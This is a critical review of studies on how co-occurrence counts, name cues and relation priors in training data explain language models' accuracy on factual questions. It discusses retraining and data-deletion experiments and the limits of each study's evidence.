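They tested the predictor on 24 models, with 14 million to 176 billion parameters, and about 12,700 facts from Elazar and colleagues' collection of reworded questions. They wrote 20 wordings for each relation and had each model respond 20 times to each wording, which gives 400 responses per fact. They counted a response as correct if it contained the answer.

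For Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, the logarithm of the co-occurrence count had an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for) of 0.602. With MI it was 0.853, and adding model size raised it only to 0.856. The raw count had an $R^2$ of about zero because a few enormous counts dominate the fit.

The formula's advantage was largest among rare facts. For the 20% of facts with the lowest co-occurrence counts, the logarithm of the count had an $R^2$ of 0.047 for Pythia-12B, compared with 0.757 for the version of the formula that includes model size. When all the counts are low, how common each name is by itself evidently matters a lot. A subject that rarely appears without the answer is easier to associate with it than one that appears in many other contexts.

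But these $R^2$ values come from grouping facts with similar scores and fitting the line to each group's average accuracy, which removes most of the differences between individual facts. Jiang and colleagues also report the line's mean squared error on single facts, which for Pythia-12B was 0.087 with the logarithm of the count and 0.075 with MI. The square root of 0.075 is about 0.27, so a typical prediction for a single fact is off by about 27 percentage points.

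That is a large error when most facts have an accuracy below 20%. For the smallest model, Pythia-14M, the fitted line had an error of 0.072, while the paper's distribution of scores implies that predicting the same average accuracy for every fact would give an error below 0.05. For Pythia-12B, such a constant prediction would have an error of roughly 0.05 to 0.07, so the line may be no better there either. This can happen because the line is fitted to group averages, and a group with a handful of facts may count as much as one with hundreds.

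Some of the error may come from the test itself. Pythia-14M got almost everything wrong but scored at least 80% on 598 facts, about 5% of the total. The next three sizes of Pythia also scored at least 80% on exactly 598 facts each. A model with 14 million parameters is unlikely to have learned these facts so well while models up to eleven times larger learned no more. The scoring rule may have given credit for something trivial, such as repeating a name that contains the answer. Exposure wouldn't predict such successes well, so they add to the error of any count-based predictor.

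Even at the highest scores, the fitted lines for four of the larger models reach an accuracy of only 53% to 63%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is a limit on what pretraining alone can make a model retain, but the apparent limit probably depends at least partly on how the questions are asked. The much smaller models that Christoph and colleagues trained got around 80% or more of the most frequent facts right on a multiple-choice test with natural wording. The 53% to 63% figures are averages over 20 wordings, including strange ones such as "[name]'s cradle was in". In one of the models, accuracy on birthplaces ranged from 19% to 28% depending on the wording.

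The formula also leaves out the relation, so it gives a pair of names one score whatever the question.

### Retraining without the relevant documents

To test whether the documents cause the rise in accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web text. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each group of counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions and trained a second model on what was left. The deletions removed about 30% of C4 because some questions were about entities that appear together in very many documents.

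The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions with few, where both models did badly. This is good evidence that the documents cause much of the accuracy on well-documented questions.

But the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The researchers tried to allow for this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model should do worse on those questions too. A better control would have been a third model, trained after deleting the same amount of unrelated text. Still, a slight general weakness is unlikely to explain a large drop on well-documented questions and almost no drop on the others, unless it affects well-documented facts in particular.

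The accuracy that remains after the deletion would be at least as useful as the drop, because it estimates how often the model would be right without having learned the facts directly. The second model's right answers should come from guesses or inference, except where the entity linker missed documents that contain the facts.

Kandpal and colleagues report only the difference in accuracy between the two models, so this estimate isn't available. The difference can't replace it, because a 20-point drop could be from 60% to 40%, which leaves two-thirds as many right answers, or from 25% to 5%, which leaves only a fifth as many.

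If deleting the documents hardly changed accuracy on rare questions, then most of the first model's right answers to them, however few, didn't depend on those documents. But with only 100 questions in each group, a real difference of a few points would be hard to detect.

Even if the remaining accuracy were published, it wouldn't show what share of the original answers were guesses, because the second model may have guessed some answers that the first recalled.

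### Editing part of the training text

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes less computation than training a model from scratch twice. It uses the intermediate versions of a model that some developers save during training. The researcher picks facts that one saved version answers correctly and finds the relevant documents in the text the model read since the previous saved version. The researcher then edits or replaces those documents and repeats that stretch of training from the previous version. Any difference between the new version and the original comes from the edits, apart from random variation between runs.

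Nadkarni and colleagues applied this to facts, selecting documents that mention both the subject and the object. The edits had consistent effects, but deleting the documents did not always stop the model from learning the fact. They conclude that current ways of finding relevant documents don't fully explain what a model can do.

One reason may be that the search misses documents. Another may be that the saved version of the model had already trained on earlier text, and the edits don't undo that training. If the model had already read about Lindgren's birthplace several times, editing one later stretch of text wouldn't make the fact new to it. The method can therefore test whether certain documents matter, but the accuracy left after the edits isn't a reliable estimate of the guess rate.

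### Removing facts from Persian text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed information in several ways and compared the results. They mainly asked whether a model can use facts learned from English text to answer in Persian. They took a model trained on English and continued training it on Persian text from which they had removed certain facts. If the model could still answer in Persian, it had either carried the fact over from English or answered without it.

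The study used 500 facts, 25 for each of 20 relations. The subjects of 386 facts are prominent worldwide, and those of the other 114 have roots in Iran or the Persian-speaking world. The 572-million-parameter model was first trained on about 187 billion tokens of English and code. It was then trained on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, along with some of the earlier material to help it retain what it had learned.

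The researchers made four altered versions of the Persian text:

- They deleted every sentence that contains both the subject and the object of one of the facts.
- They deleted every sentence that mentions a subject at all.
- They replaced every sentence that mentions a subject with a neutral one, which keeps the name but says nothing related to the fact.
- As a control, they deleted random sentences that mention none of the subjects or objects.

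Kandpal's experiment lacked this control, which removes nearly as much text as deleting all mentions of the subject but leaves the evidence for the facts in place.

The test gave the model the right answer and four wrong ones. The researchers put each option into five Persian sentences and counted the option with the highest average probability as the model's choice. Picking at random would be right 20% of the time. They ran the test once with random wrong answers, drawn from the answers to other questions about the same relation, and once with hard ones, such as other major Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian. A name cue often helps rule out random wrong answers but is much less useful against hard ones.

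| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian, hard wrong answers | Accuracy in Persian, random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model only) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences containing subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence containing the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| With the subject only in neutral sentences | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
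| Without random unrelated sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

Deleting every mention of the subjects lowered accuracy by 14 points when the wrong answers were hard and by 19 when they were random, while deleting random sentences made almost no difference. Oji and colleagues can therefore attribute the drop to losing information about the subjects rather than to having less text.

Deleting only the sentences that contain both names had less than half of this effect. Much of what the model learned about the facts from Persian text therefore came from text that a sentence-level count would miss. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model picked up the facts from the wider document, where the subject and object appear in neighbouring sentences. The model may also have inferred some answers from other facts about the subject that remained in the text. Both explanations fit the results, because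 deleting every mention of a subject also removes those other facts and leaves pronouns in neighbouring sentences with no name to refer to.

### What remains after the name is gone

The model still got 32.4% right when there was no Persian text about the subjects and the wrong answers were hard to rule out. It could have used facts from English text, but it could also have guessed from the spelling of a name or from the answers that usually appear in sentences of that kind.

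Oji and colleagues use the English model's score of 26.0% as the baseline. The difference of 6.4 points equals 32 of the 500 questions. However, this baseline is probably too low as an estimate of guessing, because a model with no training in Persian has had little chance to learn Persian name cues or relation priors. A model that reads Persian should guess better even if it has never seen the person's name.

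Another comparison sorts the facts by whether the model got them right in English, since it is unlikely to have carried over those it got wrong. After all mentions of the subjects were deleted, the model was right in Persian on 24.4% of the facts it got wrong in English, when tested with hard wrong answers. This is almost the same as the English-only model's 24.1%. On the facts it got right in English, it scored 39.9%, compared with 27.5% for the English-only model. This suggests that the model carried some facts over. But the sorting also separates easy guesses from difficult ones, because a fact that is easy to guess in English is often easy to guess in Persian. A model that can read Persian could make the same guess in both languages without having learned the fact in either.

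Estimating guessing directly would require a model trained only on Persian text that never mentions the subjects. Oji and colleagues trained a model on Persian alone, and it got 35.0% right when the wrong answers were hard to rule out, but mentions of the subjects had not been removed from its training text. Retraining it without those mentions would show how many of these questions a model can answer from cues alone.

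Name cues clearly helped when the wrong answers were random. Among the facts the model got right in English, with all subject mentions deleted, it was right in Persian on 55.2% of those about Persian-related subjects and 48.7% of the others. When the wrong answers were hard, the order reversed, with 25.0% for Persian-related subjects and 41.5% for the others. A Persian name suggests an Iranian city, which is enough when the other options are Berlin and Tokyo but doesn't help much when all five cities are Iranian.

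The 25.0% is very uncertain, though. In English with hard wrong answers, the model got 21.1% of the 114 Persian-related facts right, which is about 24 facts, so the 25.0% represents about six right answers. Hard wrong answers also penalise partial knowledge, not just guessing. A model might have learned that someone was born in southern Iran but not in which city, and it would get credit for this with random wrong answers but might not with hard ones.

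### Does it help to see the name alone?

The neutral sentences test whether a model does better just because a name is familiar. If it did, popularity could raise accuracy without adding any information about the fact. For each type of subject, such as a person or a city, Oji and colleagues wrote 100 sentences that are true of every subject of that type and avoid words connected to the facts they were testing. They then replaced each original sentence with one of these.

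The neutral sentences lowered accuracy compared with deleting the name, from 32.4% to 28.0% with hard wrong answers and from 42.4% to 35.2% with random ones. The researchers suggest that the model may have formed a shallow association with the Persian name that interfered with what it had learned in English, or that the repeated sentences may have damaged the model more generally.

But when they put the same test in question-and-answer form, the order reversed. The model trained with neutral sentences did better than the one that never saw the names, by 2.9 points with hard wrong answers and 5.7 with random ones. So it's unclear whether familiarity with a name helps or hurts. In both forms, the differences are much smaller than the loss from deleting the real sentences.

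### When counts predict accuracy without causing it

Oji and colleagues also found that the number of times a subject appeared in the original Persian text still predicted accuracy after they deleted all those mentions. The model was not trained on the deleted mentions, so they can't have caused the relationship. The most likely explanation is that people mentioned often in Persian text are usually mentioned often in English text too, and the model had been trained on the English text.

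A correlation between counts and accuracy isn't enough to show that the counted documents taught the model the answers. A count can predict accuracy because it indicates how prominent a subject is everywhere, including in text that nobody counted. This helps explain why Wikipedia counts and page views predict accuracy fairly well for models trained on other text.

Deleting the sentences also lowered accuracy. Among facts that the model got right in English, accuracy for those whose subjects appear 100,000 to a million times in the original Persian text was 73% with the complete text and 49% with the subjects deleted. Accuracy also rose with English frequency. With the subjects deleted from the Persian text, accuracy was close to the baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in English and around 46% to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million.

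### Differences between relations

Deleting the subjects affected some relations much more than others. When the question was which country a city is the capital of, accuracy fell from 96% to 48% with hard wrong answers. For continents, it fell from 92% to 52%. The model had evidently learned most of these answers from the Persian text, even though the continent question has only six possible answers and should be fairly easy to guess.

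For occupations, spoken languages and the developers of products, accuracy fell by only 4 to 20 points and stayed between 40% and 48%. Either the model carried these facts over from English or it could guess them without having seen the name in Persian. Each relation has 25 facts, so a 4-point drop is a difference of one question.

Deleting the subjects didn't lower accuracy on places of death, because the model had never done much better than the baseline on them. Even after training on the complete Persian text, with all its sentences about these people, the model apparently hadn't learned where they died.

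## Can a frequent pairing produce the right answer without the fact?

A language model can learn that Ottawa is the capital of Canada from documents that mention both. It also learns the much simpler pattern that "Ottawa" tends to appear near "Canada". A model that had learned only this pattern could still complete "The capital of Canada is" correctly, as long as no other city appeared near "Canada" more often. Higher co-occurrence counts should therefore raise accuracy whether the model recalls facts or just names what most often appears near the subject. Retraining without the documents doesn't distinguish these explanations, because it removes both the fact and the association.

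Replacing the subject with an invented name doesn't distinguish recall from association either. No words usually appear with an invented country's name in the training text, so the original answer disappears after the swap whether the model recalled it or based it on association.

### Ranking answers by counts alone

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, measured how many facts one can get right by counting the documents that contain both a subject and a possible answer. They used 8,856 LAMA facts and four open models (three sizes of GPT-Neo and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J). All four were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection, so Kang and Choi could do the counting in the models' own training data.

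They compared the models with three baselines that rank the possible answers without a language model:

- Overall frequency, $P(o)$, ranks each answer by how often it appears in the Pile. The subject makes no difference.
- Joint frequency, $P(s,o)$, ranks each answer by how often it appears with the subject.
- Pointwise mutual information, $\log\frac{P(o\mid s)}{P(o)}$, uses the same ratio as Jiang and colleagues' predictor to discount answers that are common everywhere.

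In Kang and Choi's illustration, 246 documents mention Canada with Toronto and 19 mention it with Ottawa, so Toronto ranks higher by joint frequency. If Toronto appeared in 1,000 documents altogether and Ottawa in 50, then 38% of the documents that mention Ottawa would also mention Canada, compared with 25% for Toronto, and Ottawa would rank higher by pointwise mutual information. The example is hypothetical, though later work sometimes cites "Toronto" as an answer that models actually gave.

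None of the baselines uses the wording of the question. The relation affects their answers only through the list of permitted answers, which Kang and Choi varied. The loosest list was the models' whole vocabulary without function words such as "the". The tightest contained only the words that are correct answers to some question about the same relation. With the tightest list, the joint-frequency baseline got about 60% of the facts right, matching GPT-J.

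### Why the same score doesn't mean the same method

The tight list makes the baseline's task much easier. For questions about capitals, it contains only capitals, so Toronto would be on it only if the test also asked for the capital of Ontario. The list already excludes most of the cities that a reader who ignored the word "capital" might choose, so the baseline doesn't have to understand the word. The tight list also helps GPT-J, which does worse with looser lists, so it too has some trouble working out what kind of answer the question needs.

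Two methods that each get 60% right may also be right about different questions. They could both be right on the same 60% of the questions, or on as few as 20%. Even complete overlap would be weak evidence that a model was guessing from frequent pairings. Canada and Ottawa appear together partly because Ottawa is the capital, so a model that had learned every capital would still often name the city that appears most frequently with the country.

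The wrong answers are more informative. When the joint-frequency baseline is wrong, it always picks a word that appears with the subject at least as often as the right answer does. GPT-J picked a word with a higher count than the right answer in only 38% of its failures. In the other 62%, ties aside, the word it picked appeared with the subject less often than the right answer did. If this analysis used the same tight lists, GPT-J departed from the baseline's method on at least a quarter of all the questions.

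### What GPT-J got wrong

Kang and Choi give five examples of failures in which the wrong answer had the higher count:

| Question | Right answer (documents) | GPT-J's answer (documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Tim Mitchell born? | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Where was *La Promesse* created? | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
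| Where is Were Ilu? | Ethiopia (129) | Israel (254) |

A model that had never read about Tim Mitchell could also wrongly answer "London", because London is a typical answer to questions about birthplaces and his name sounds English. GPT-J's mistake may therefore not be due to how often London appears with his name. The name is also common enough that the 246 documents probably concern several people. Similarly, the French title of *La Promesse* is reason enough to guess France.

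Kang and Choi grouped the facts by the share of the subject's documents that also contain the right answer. The proportion of failures involving a word with a higher count than the right answer rose from zero in the group where nearly all of those documents contain the answer to 95% in the group where almost none do.

Much of this rise follows from how the counts are compared. No wrong answer can have a higher count than the right one if the right one appears in every document that mentions the subject, but almost every wrong answer will if the right one appears in hardly any, even a wrong answer chosen for an unrelated reason. Correcting for this requires knowing how often a wrong answer picked at random from the list has a higher count than the right one, which Kang and Choi don't report.

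GPT-J's wrong answers in the lowest group reportedly appeared, on average, in 26% of the subject's documents. These answers weren't obscure words, but common words such as "London" and "France" appear in many documents, whatever the subject.

Kang and Choi also trained the models further on about 20,000 other LAMA facts. All but the smallest model could then repeat most of those facts, but they still did worse on the ones whose subject and answer rarely appear together in the Pile. Other words that often appear with the subject may have interfered, or the models may have already partly learned the frequent facts from reading them many times. When Kang and Choi left the half of the facts with the strongest pairings out of the training set, GPT-J learned the remaining rare facts better but did no better on rare facts it hadn't been shown. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also more accurate on facts with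 higher co-occurrence counts, though the counts came from the Pile as a substitute for their own training text.

### Do newer models prefer frequent companions?

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, made a similar comparison for newer models. They asked the models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born, and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and each answer.

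| Questions | Models | Wrong answers with a higher count than the right one |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA facts | GPT-J | 38% |
| Film directors | Llama 3, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 | 5–10% |
| Song performers | Llama 3, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 | 9–16% |
| Players' birthplaces | Llama 3, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 | 33–47% |

For a 2023 version of ChatGPT, the figure was roughly 20% to 40%. These numbers aren't strictly comparable with GPT-J's, because the newer models answered freely instead of choosing from a list, and Wikipedia is only part of their training data. Still, when the newer models get a film's director wrong, they clearly don't usually name someone who is often mentioned with the film. For four of the five Llama and Qwen models, at least half of the wrongly named directors never appeared in the same Wikipedia article as the film.

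The birthplace results look more like Kang and Choi's, but the counts are tiny. The median player that ChatGPT got wrong shared only one article with his real birthplace, so any city that shared two articles with him had a higher count. ChatGPT's wrong answers also repeated cities so often that only 13% were distinct, compared with 79% for film directors. This suggests a relation prior for well-known cities.

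Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, blocked the flow of information inside the model from the subject's name to the point where the model predicts the answer, and measured how much the prediction changed. They classed an error as based on an association with the subject if the prediction changed more than it did for the average correct answer. For LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) met this standard, which is demanding because many correct answers would fail it too.

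Such errors made up 1% of all answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of those about the most popular. This fits the idea that a model must be trained on text about a subject before it can mix up the things mentioned with that subject. However, the method doesn't count pairings in the training text, and an answer guessed from the spelling of a name would also change when the name is blocked.

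*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) examined phrases that trigger a particular wrong output from the open model OLMo-7B. For each phrase, it calculated what share of the training documents containing it also contain the wrong output, and compared this with how reliably the phrase produces the error. The paper treats the relationship between the two measures as evidence that the errors come from associations in the training text. But a set of known errors can't show how often the same associations lead to correct answers.

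Results on fame alone are mixed. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that 22 models tended to choose well-known wrong options in multiple-choice tests. In its example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the less famous Marie de' Medici. (Both women married Henry IV of France, so fame may not be the only reason for the confusion.)

By contrast, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found fewer errors about scientists when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. One GPT setting was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% otherwise. Perhaps the models have learned enough about famous scientists to rule them out. A famous person isn't necessarily mentioned often alongside the subject, so neither result settles whether models answer from frequent pairings.

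### Estimating the effect of a pairing

The ideal experiment would change which object appears most often with a subject and retrain the model. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tried to estimate the result without retraining in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022). They studied 32 BERT-type models whose training text was known, and counted how often subjects and objects appear in the same sentence.

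They compared the entity that appears most often with each subject to the next most frequent one of the same type, and checked which the model predicted. For the web browser Safari, these are Apple (269 sentences) and Google (256). Some questions asked about a different relation that takes the same type of answer, such as "Safari was sold to ___" instead of "Safari is a product of ___". A model that ignores the relation should answer "Apple" to both. The model answered "Apple" to "Safari is a product of ___" but "Boeing" to "Safari was sold to ___", so the wording had some effect on its answer.

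To keep the size of the count from distorting the comparison, Elazar and colleagues sorted the counts into five groups and compared companions within each group:

$$\text{effect}=\sum_c \big[P(Y\mid T=1,c)-P(Y\mid T=0,c)\big]\,P(c)$$

$T$ is 1 for the most frequent companion and 0 for the other, $c$ is the count group, and $Y$ means that the model predicts the companion in question. The effect was 18.5 percentage points for the smaller BERT and about the same for 25 retrained copies of BERT. It was only 5.8 points for a version of RoBERTa, a related model, which was more strongly influenced by the object's association with the question's wording. Models with random parameters showed almost no effect.

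This is a causal estimate only if the researchers have accounted for everything that affects both the pairing and the prediction. They call this assumption strong and untestable, and it probably fails for questions about who manufactures a product. Many product names contain the manufacturer's name, which makes the two appear together and also gives away the answer. The effect was largest for these questions, at 57.7 points, compared with only 1.9 points for birthplaces.

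The estimate also depends on questions that BERT may misinterpret. Some just add "not", as in "Paris is not the capital of ___", and BERT still fills the blank with "France". It could do this because it merely associates Paris with France, or because it learned the capital and ignored the "not". These answers are therefore better evidence that BERT often ignores part of the question than that it never learned the facts.

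### Texts that state a fact and texts that imply it

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tried to teach models the association and the fact separately. They made up 20 countries, each with a capital famous for an animal. For example, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. They then trained LLaMA 3 and Gemma models further on one of two sets of texts.

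The first set states each fact in about ten different ways, such as "Copperton is the capital of Andoria." The second set only implies the facts. In one passage, four cities are each assigned a colour, with green for Copperton, and the capital of Andoria is then described as green. Other passages are multiple-choice questions in which the answer is a letter. The reader has to use the colour or letter to connect the country to the right city.

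Both versions of LLaMA 3 8B answered every direct question correctly, but they differed a great deal on questions that required doing something with the fact:

| Question | Trained on statements | Trained on implied facts |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' famous animals is faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
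| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The model trained on statements also gave "Copperton" almost exactly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". The model trained on implied facts gave the city a much higher probability without the "not".

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the statements mostly taught the models which words go together. They argue that models learn this association because it is easier to learn and is enough to predict the next word. Once the model predicts "Copperton" every time, it has hardly any prediction error left from which to learn the relation. To test this, they reset the upper two-thirds of the model's layers, where they had found most of the association, and trained it on the statements again. Accuracy on the question that combines two facts rose from 38.8%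 to 51.2%.

This is good evidence that a model can answer a direct question correctly from knowledge it can't use for much else. But the model trained on statements had learned more than bare association, since it was right 38.8% of the time, while a random guess among 20 animals would be right 5% of the time.

The second set of texts also pairs Andoria with Copperton, which appears in every passage about Andoria's capital alongside other cities chosen at random. If the researchers chose new random cities for each passage, Copperton was still the city that appeared most often with Andoria, and counting documents would easily reveal the pairing. The experiment therefore compares two ways of presenting a pairing and can't show what a model learns without one. The multiple-choice passages may also have helped simply by giving the model practice at answering questions.

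The experiment used only 40 facts and models that had already finished pretraining. The difference was smaller for real facts recently added to Wikipedia. On questions that combine several facts, LLaMA 3 8B got 61.3% right after training on statements and 74.6% after training on implied facts.

Some evidence from pretraining also suggests that models learn more than association from frequent pairings. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined when a model develops a simple mathematical rule that turns its internal representation of a relation's subject into that of the object. In OLMo and GPT-J, such a rule was much more likely to exist for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together. Capitals and official languages, for example, have separate rules, so a rule can't be an association that ignores the relation. However, this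 result concerns averages over whole relations and doesn't show how the model answered any single question.

### Questions that separate association from recall

A fairly simple test is to ask about two relations of the same entity that have different answers of the same type, such as Canada's capital (Ottawa) and its largest city (Toronto). A model that only names the city most often paired with Canada in its training text gives the same answer to both questions, so it scores zero if the test gives credit only when both answers are correct.

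One can also keep the pair the same and change the relation. Barack Obama worked in Chicago but was born in Honolulu. A model that says he was born in Chicago may have learned that he is connected to the city without learning how. (Cheang and colleagues make a similar point with the claim that he studied in Chicago, which they take to be correct. In fact, he taught there.)

A co-occurrence count can't detect a wrong relation between two entities. For example, Fan and colleagues' system extracts the relation from each sentence and then discards it, so it would give "Obama was born in Chicago" as high a reward as "Obama worked in Chicago".

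Questions where the most frequent pairing is wrong are useful for a similar reason. London appears with Tim Mitchell's name 13 times as often as Detroit, the correct answer, and both his name and the wording of the question also suggest London. "Detroit" would therefore be good evidence of recall. An answer of "London" would be poor evidence of association, because the model could have guessed it from the name or the wording.

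When a wrong answer appears with the subject more often than the right one, accuracy may be low simply because the right answer tends to be rare. To test whether the frequent wrong answer misleads the model, a fairer comparison would use two groups of questions whose right answers have equal counts, say 19 documents each. Only one group would have wrong answers with higher counts. If the model did equally well on both groups, those wrong answers probably wouldn't matter much.

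*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) examined questions about which of two things is larger. In most of its datasets, the more popular thing is usually the larger one, so a model could do well by choosing the better-known option without knowing which is larger. Atoms are an exception. The more popular atom is the larger one only 24% of the time, because the familiar elements are light ones such as hydrogen and carbon.

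A model could still pass these tests by association if it linked "Canada" and "capital" together to Ottawa, and "Canada" and "largest city" to Toronto. But it would then have learned which city belongs to which relation, which is most of what it means to have learned the fact. It may still overlook a "not" or fail to combine the fact with another, as Zhang and colleagues' models did after training on plain statements.

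## Why are some rare entities answered correctly?

Csepel SC is a Hungarian sports club. In one large collection of training text, its name appears with "Budapest" in only 172 passages, while "Ohio" appears with "Columbus" in 1.2 million. Yet a language model trained on this text did much better on the club's headquarters than on Ohio's capital. Jiang and colleagues list both among the facts that the co-occurrence count predicts badly. They also list the citizenship of Liis Lemsalu, an Estonian singer, which the model got right more often than not, although her name appears with the answer in just 160 passages.

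There are at least five possible explanations for a right answer about something that rarely appears in the training text, and they make different predictions:

- The model learned the fact from a few clear documents. It should then sometimes be right even when the name is misleading and the answer is unusual, and it should fail if those documents are deleted.
- The name suggests the answer. The model should then do about as well on people it has never read about, and make predictable mistakes when a name misleads.
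- The relation prior happens to be right. The right answers should then mostly be typical ones, such as London for a birthplace, and the model should often give them even when the question leaves out the subject.
- The answer follows from other facts that the model learned. Accuracy should then depend on how much text there is about the subject, including text that never mentions the answer.
- The count missed text that states the fact. A better search should then find that text, and deleting only the documents that the first search found should make little difference.

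Several of these can be true of the same answer.

### Two rare facts and two common ones

Jiang and colleagues give the following counts and accuracies:

| Subject and answer | Passages with the subject | Passages with both | Share of the subject's passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csepel SC, Budapest | 398 | 172 | 43% | 65.5% |
| Liis Lemsalu, Estonia | 307 | 160 | 52% | 57.0% |
| Ohio, Columbus | 11,894,303 | 1,210,957 | 10% | 19.3% |
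| Paris, Europe | 20,902,571 | 3,761,610 | 18% | 4.3% |

They attribute the two rare successes to concentrated exposure, writing that the answer "almost always" appears alongside these subjects. The counts, 43% and 52%, don't support "almost always", but these shares are still four to five times as high as Ohio's. A model trained on any text about Lemsalu had a good chance of encountering "Estonia" nearby, and there was little other text about her to weaken the connection.

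Unfortunately, both names also suggest the answers. Csepel is a district of Budapest, so the club's name indicates its location. Even a model that only recognised the name as Hungarian could reasonably guess the capital. "Liis Lemsalu" looks Estonian, so a model could answer a question about her citizenship from her name alone.

The other explanations are hard to rule out. The relation prior explains little on its own in the case of Estonia, which is an uncommon answer to questions about citizenship. But it could contribute to the answer for Csepel SC, since organisations often have their headquarters in the capital. The model may also have inferred the club's location from what it learned about the district. A search for "Csepel SC" would also miss any passage that calls the club just "Csepel".

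The counts are therefore what we'd expect if the model had learned the facts, but they are also compatible with guessing from the name. A better test of learning would be to ask about one of the many Estonian citizens with Russian names, choosing someone who also has about 300 passages, half of them mentioning Estonia. Concentrated exposure would be a much better explanation than the name if the model did as well on this person as on Lemsalu, and a much worse one if it usually answered "Russia".

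The comparison with Ohio doesn't help much either. Most passages about Ohio don't mention Columbus, and many presumably mention other cities, which is one reason to expect low accuracy on Ohio. Jiang and colleagues designed a predictor to account for this, but it would still score Ohio and Columbus higher than Csepel SC and Budapest, because the score also rises with how often a pair occurs.

The wording of the question may explain the 19.3% score for Ohio. The paper's table gives the question as "The capital of Ohio is", but all the wordings in the paper's list for capitals give the capital and leave out the place, as in "[name] is the capital of". If the model was given "Ohio is the capital of", the score is weak evidence of whether it knew the capital. The low score for Paris is also misleading, because the model tended to complete "Paris is located in" with "France", which is true but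 doesn't match the expected answer, "Europe".

### Taking out the easily guessed names

One way to measure how much names help is to remove the questions whose answers can be guessed from them. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) did this to LAMA with two filters in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, the first version of their *E-BERT* paper.

The first filter deletes a fact if the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". It removed 81% of the questions about manufacturers and 24% of those about capitals (the capital of Aberdeenshire is Aberdeen).

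The second filter splits a person's name, such as "Jean Marais", into "Jean" and "Marais" and has BERT complete the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and the same sentence for "Marais". It deletes the fact if the right answer to the original question is among BERT's top three completions for either part. For birthplaces and nationalities, the sentence has "city" or "country" in place of "language". The filter removed 58% of the questions about native languages and 23% of those about birthplaces in the largest part of LAMA.

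Poerner and colleagues called what was left LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". BERT's average accuracy was 5 to 10 percentage points lower on it than on the original test, and the drop was much larger for some relations. The table compares the smaller version of BERT with E-BERT, a modified version that replaces the subject's name with a vector computed from Wikipedia's text and links, so the name's spelling is not part of its input.

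| Question | Facts left after filtering | BERT, before and after | E-BERT, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 191 of 982 | 85.6% → 31.4% | 41.6% → 42.9% |
| Native language | 415 of 977 | 72.2% → 45.8% | 85.8% → 81.9% |
| Place of death | 656 of 953 | 27.9% → 15.5% | 29.7% → 21.5% |
| Place of birth | 728 of 944 | 21.1% → 9.8% | 26.4% → 20.3% |

The deleted questions might have been easier for reasons unrelated to names, and the E-BERT column helps check this. If they were, E-BERT should have lost accuracy too. Its accuracy barely fell on native languages, so BERT's 26-point drop there is probably mostly due to losing helpful names. On birthplaces, E-BERT's accuracy fell about half as much as BERT's. The people whose names suggest the right city were often born in obvious places such as Paris or Tokyo, which are easier to get right with or without the name.

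The figures also imply that BERT correctly answered about 92% of the deleted native-language questions and about 59% of the deleted birthplace questions, compared with 9.8% of the birthplace questions that remained.

But BERT may have learned some of the deleted facts instead of guessing them. The filter deletes a fact whenever the name would have been enough to guess it, even if BERT had also learned it. Accuracy on the remaining facts isn't a clean measure of recall either. Some of those names, like Daniel Ceccaldi's, are misleading and may have led BERT to a wrong answer that it wouldn't have given without a name. BERT could also still guess from the relation prior. Poerner and colleagues didn't sort the facts by popularity, so their result shows only that names matter on average, and we can only infer that they matter more for people with little text about them.

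Later models of the same generation had the same weakness. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) compares six models trained with additional information from databases of facts. On the largest part of LAMA, each scored 6 to 9 points lower after the filtering.

### Name cues in newer models

As language models have improved, they can infer more from names. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), models chose among 99 nationalities given only a person's name. A model prompted to reflect on its own answer scored 0.776. Many of the mistakes were near misses, and names differ only subtly between some nationalities, such as Belarusian and Ukrainian.

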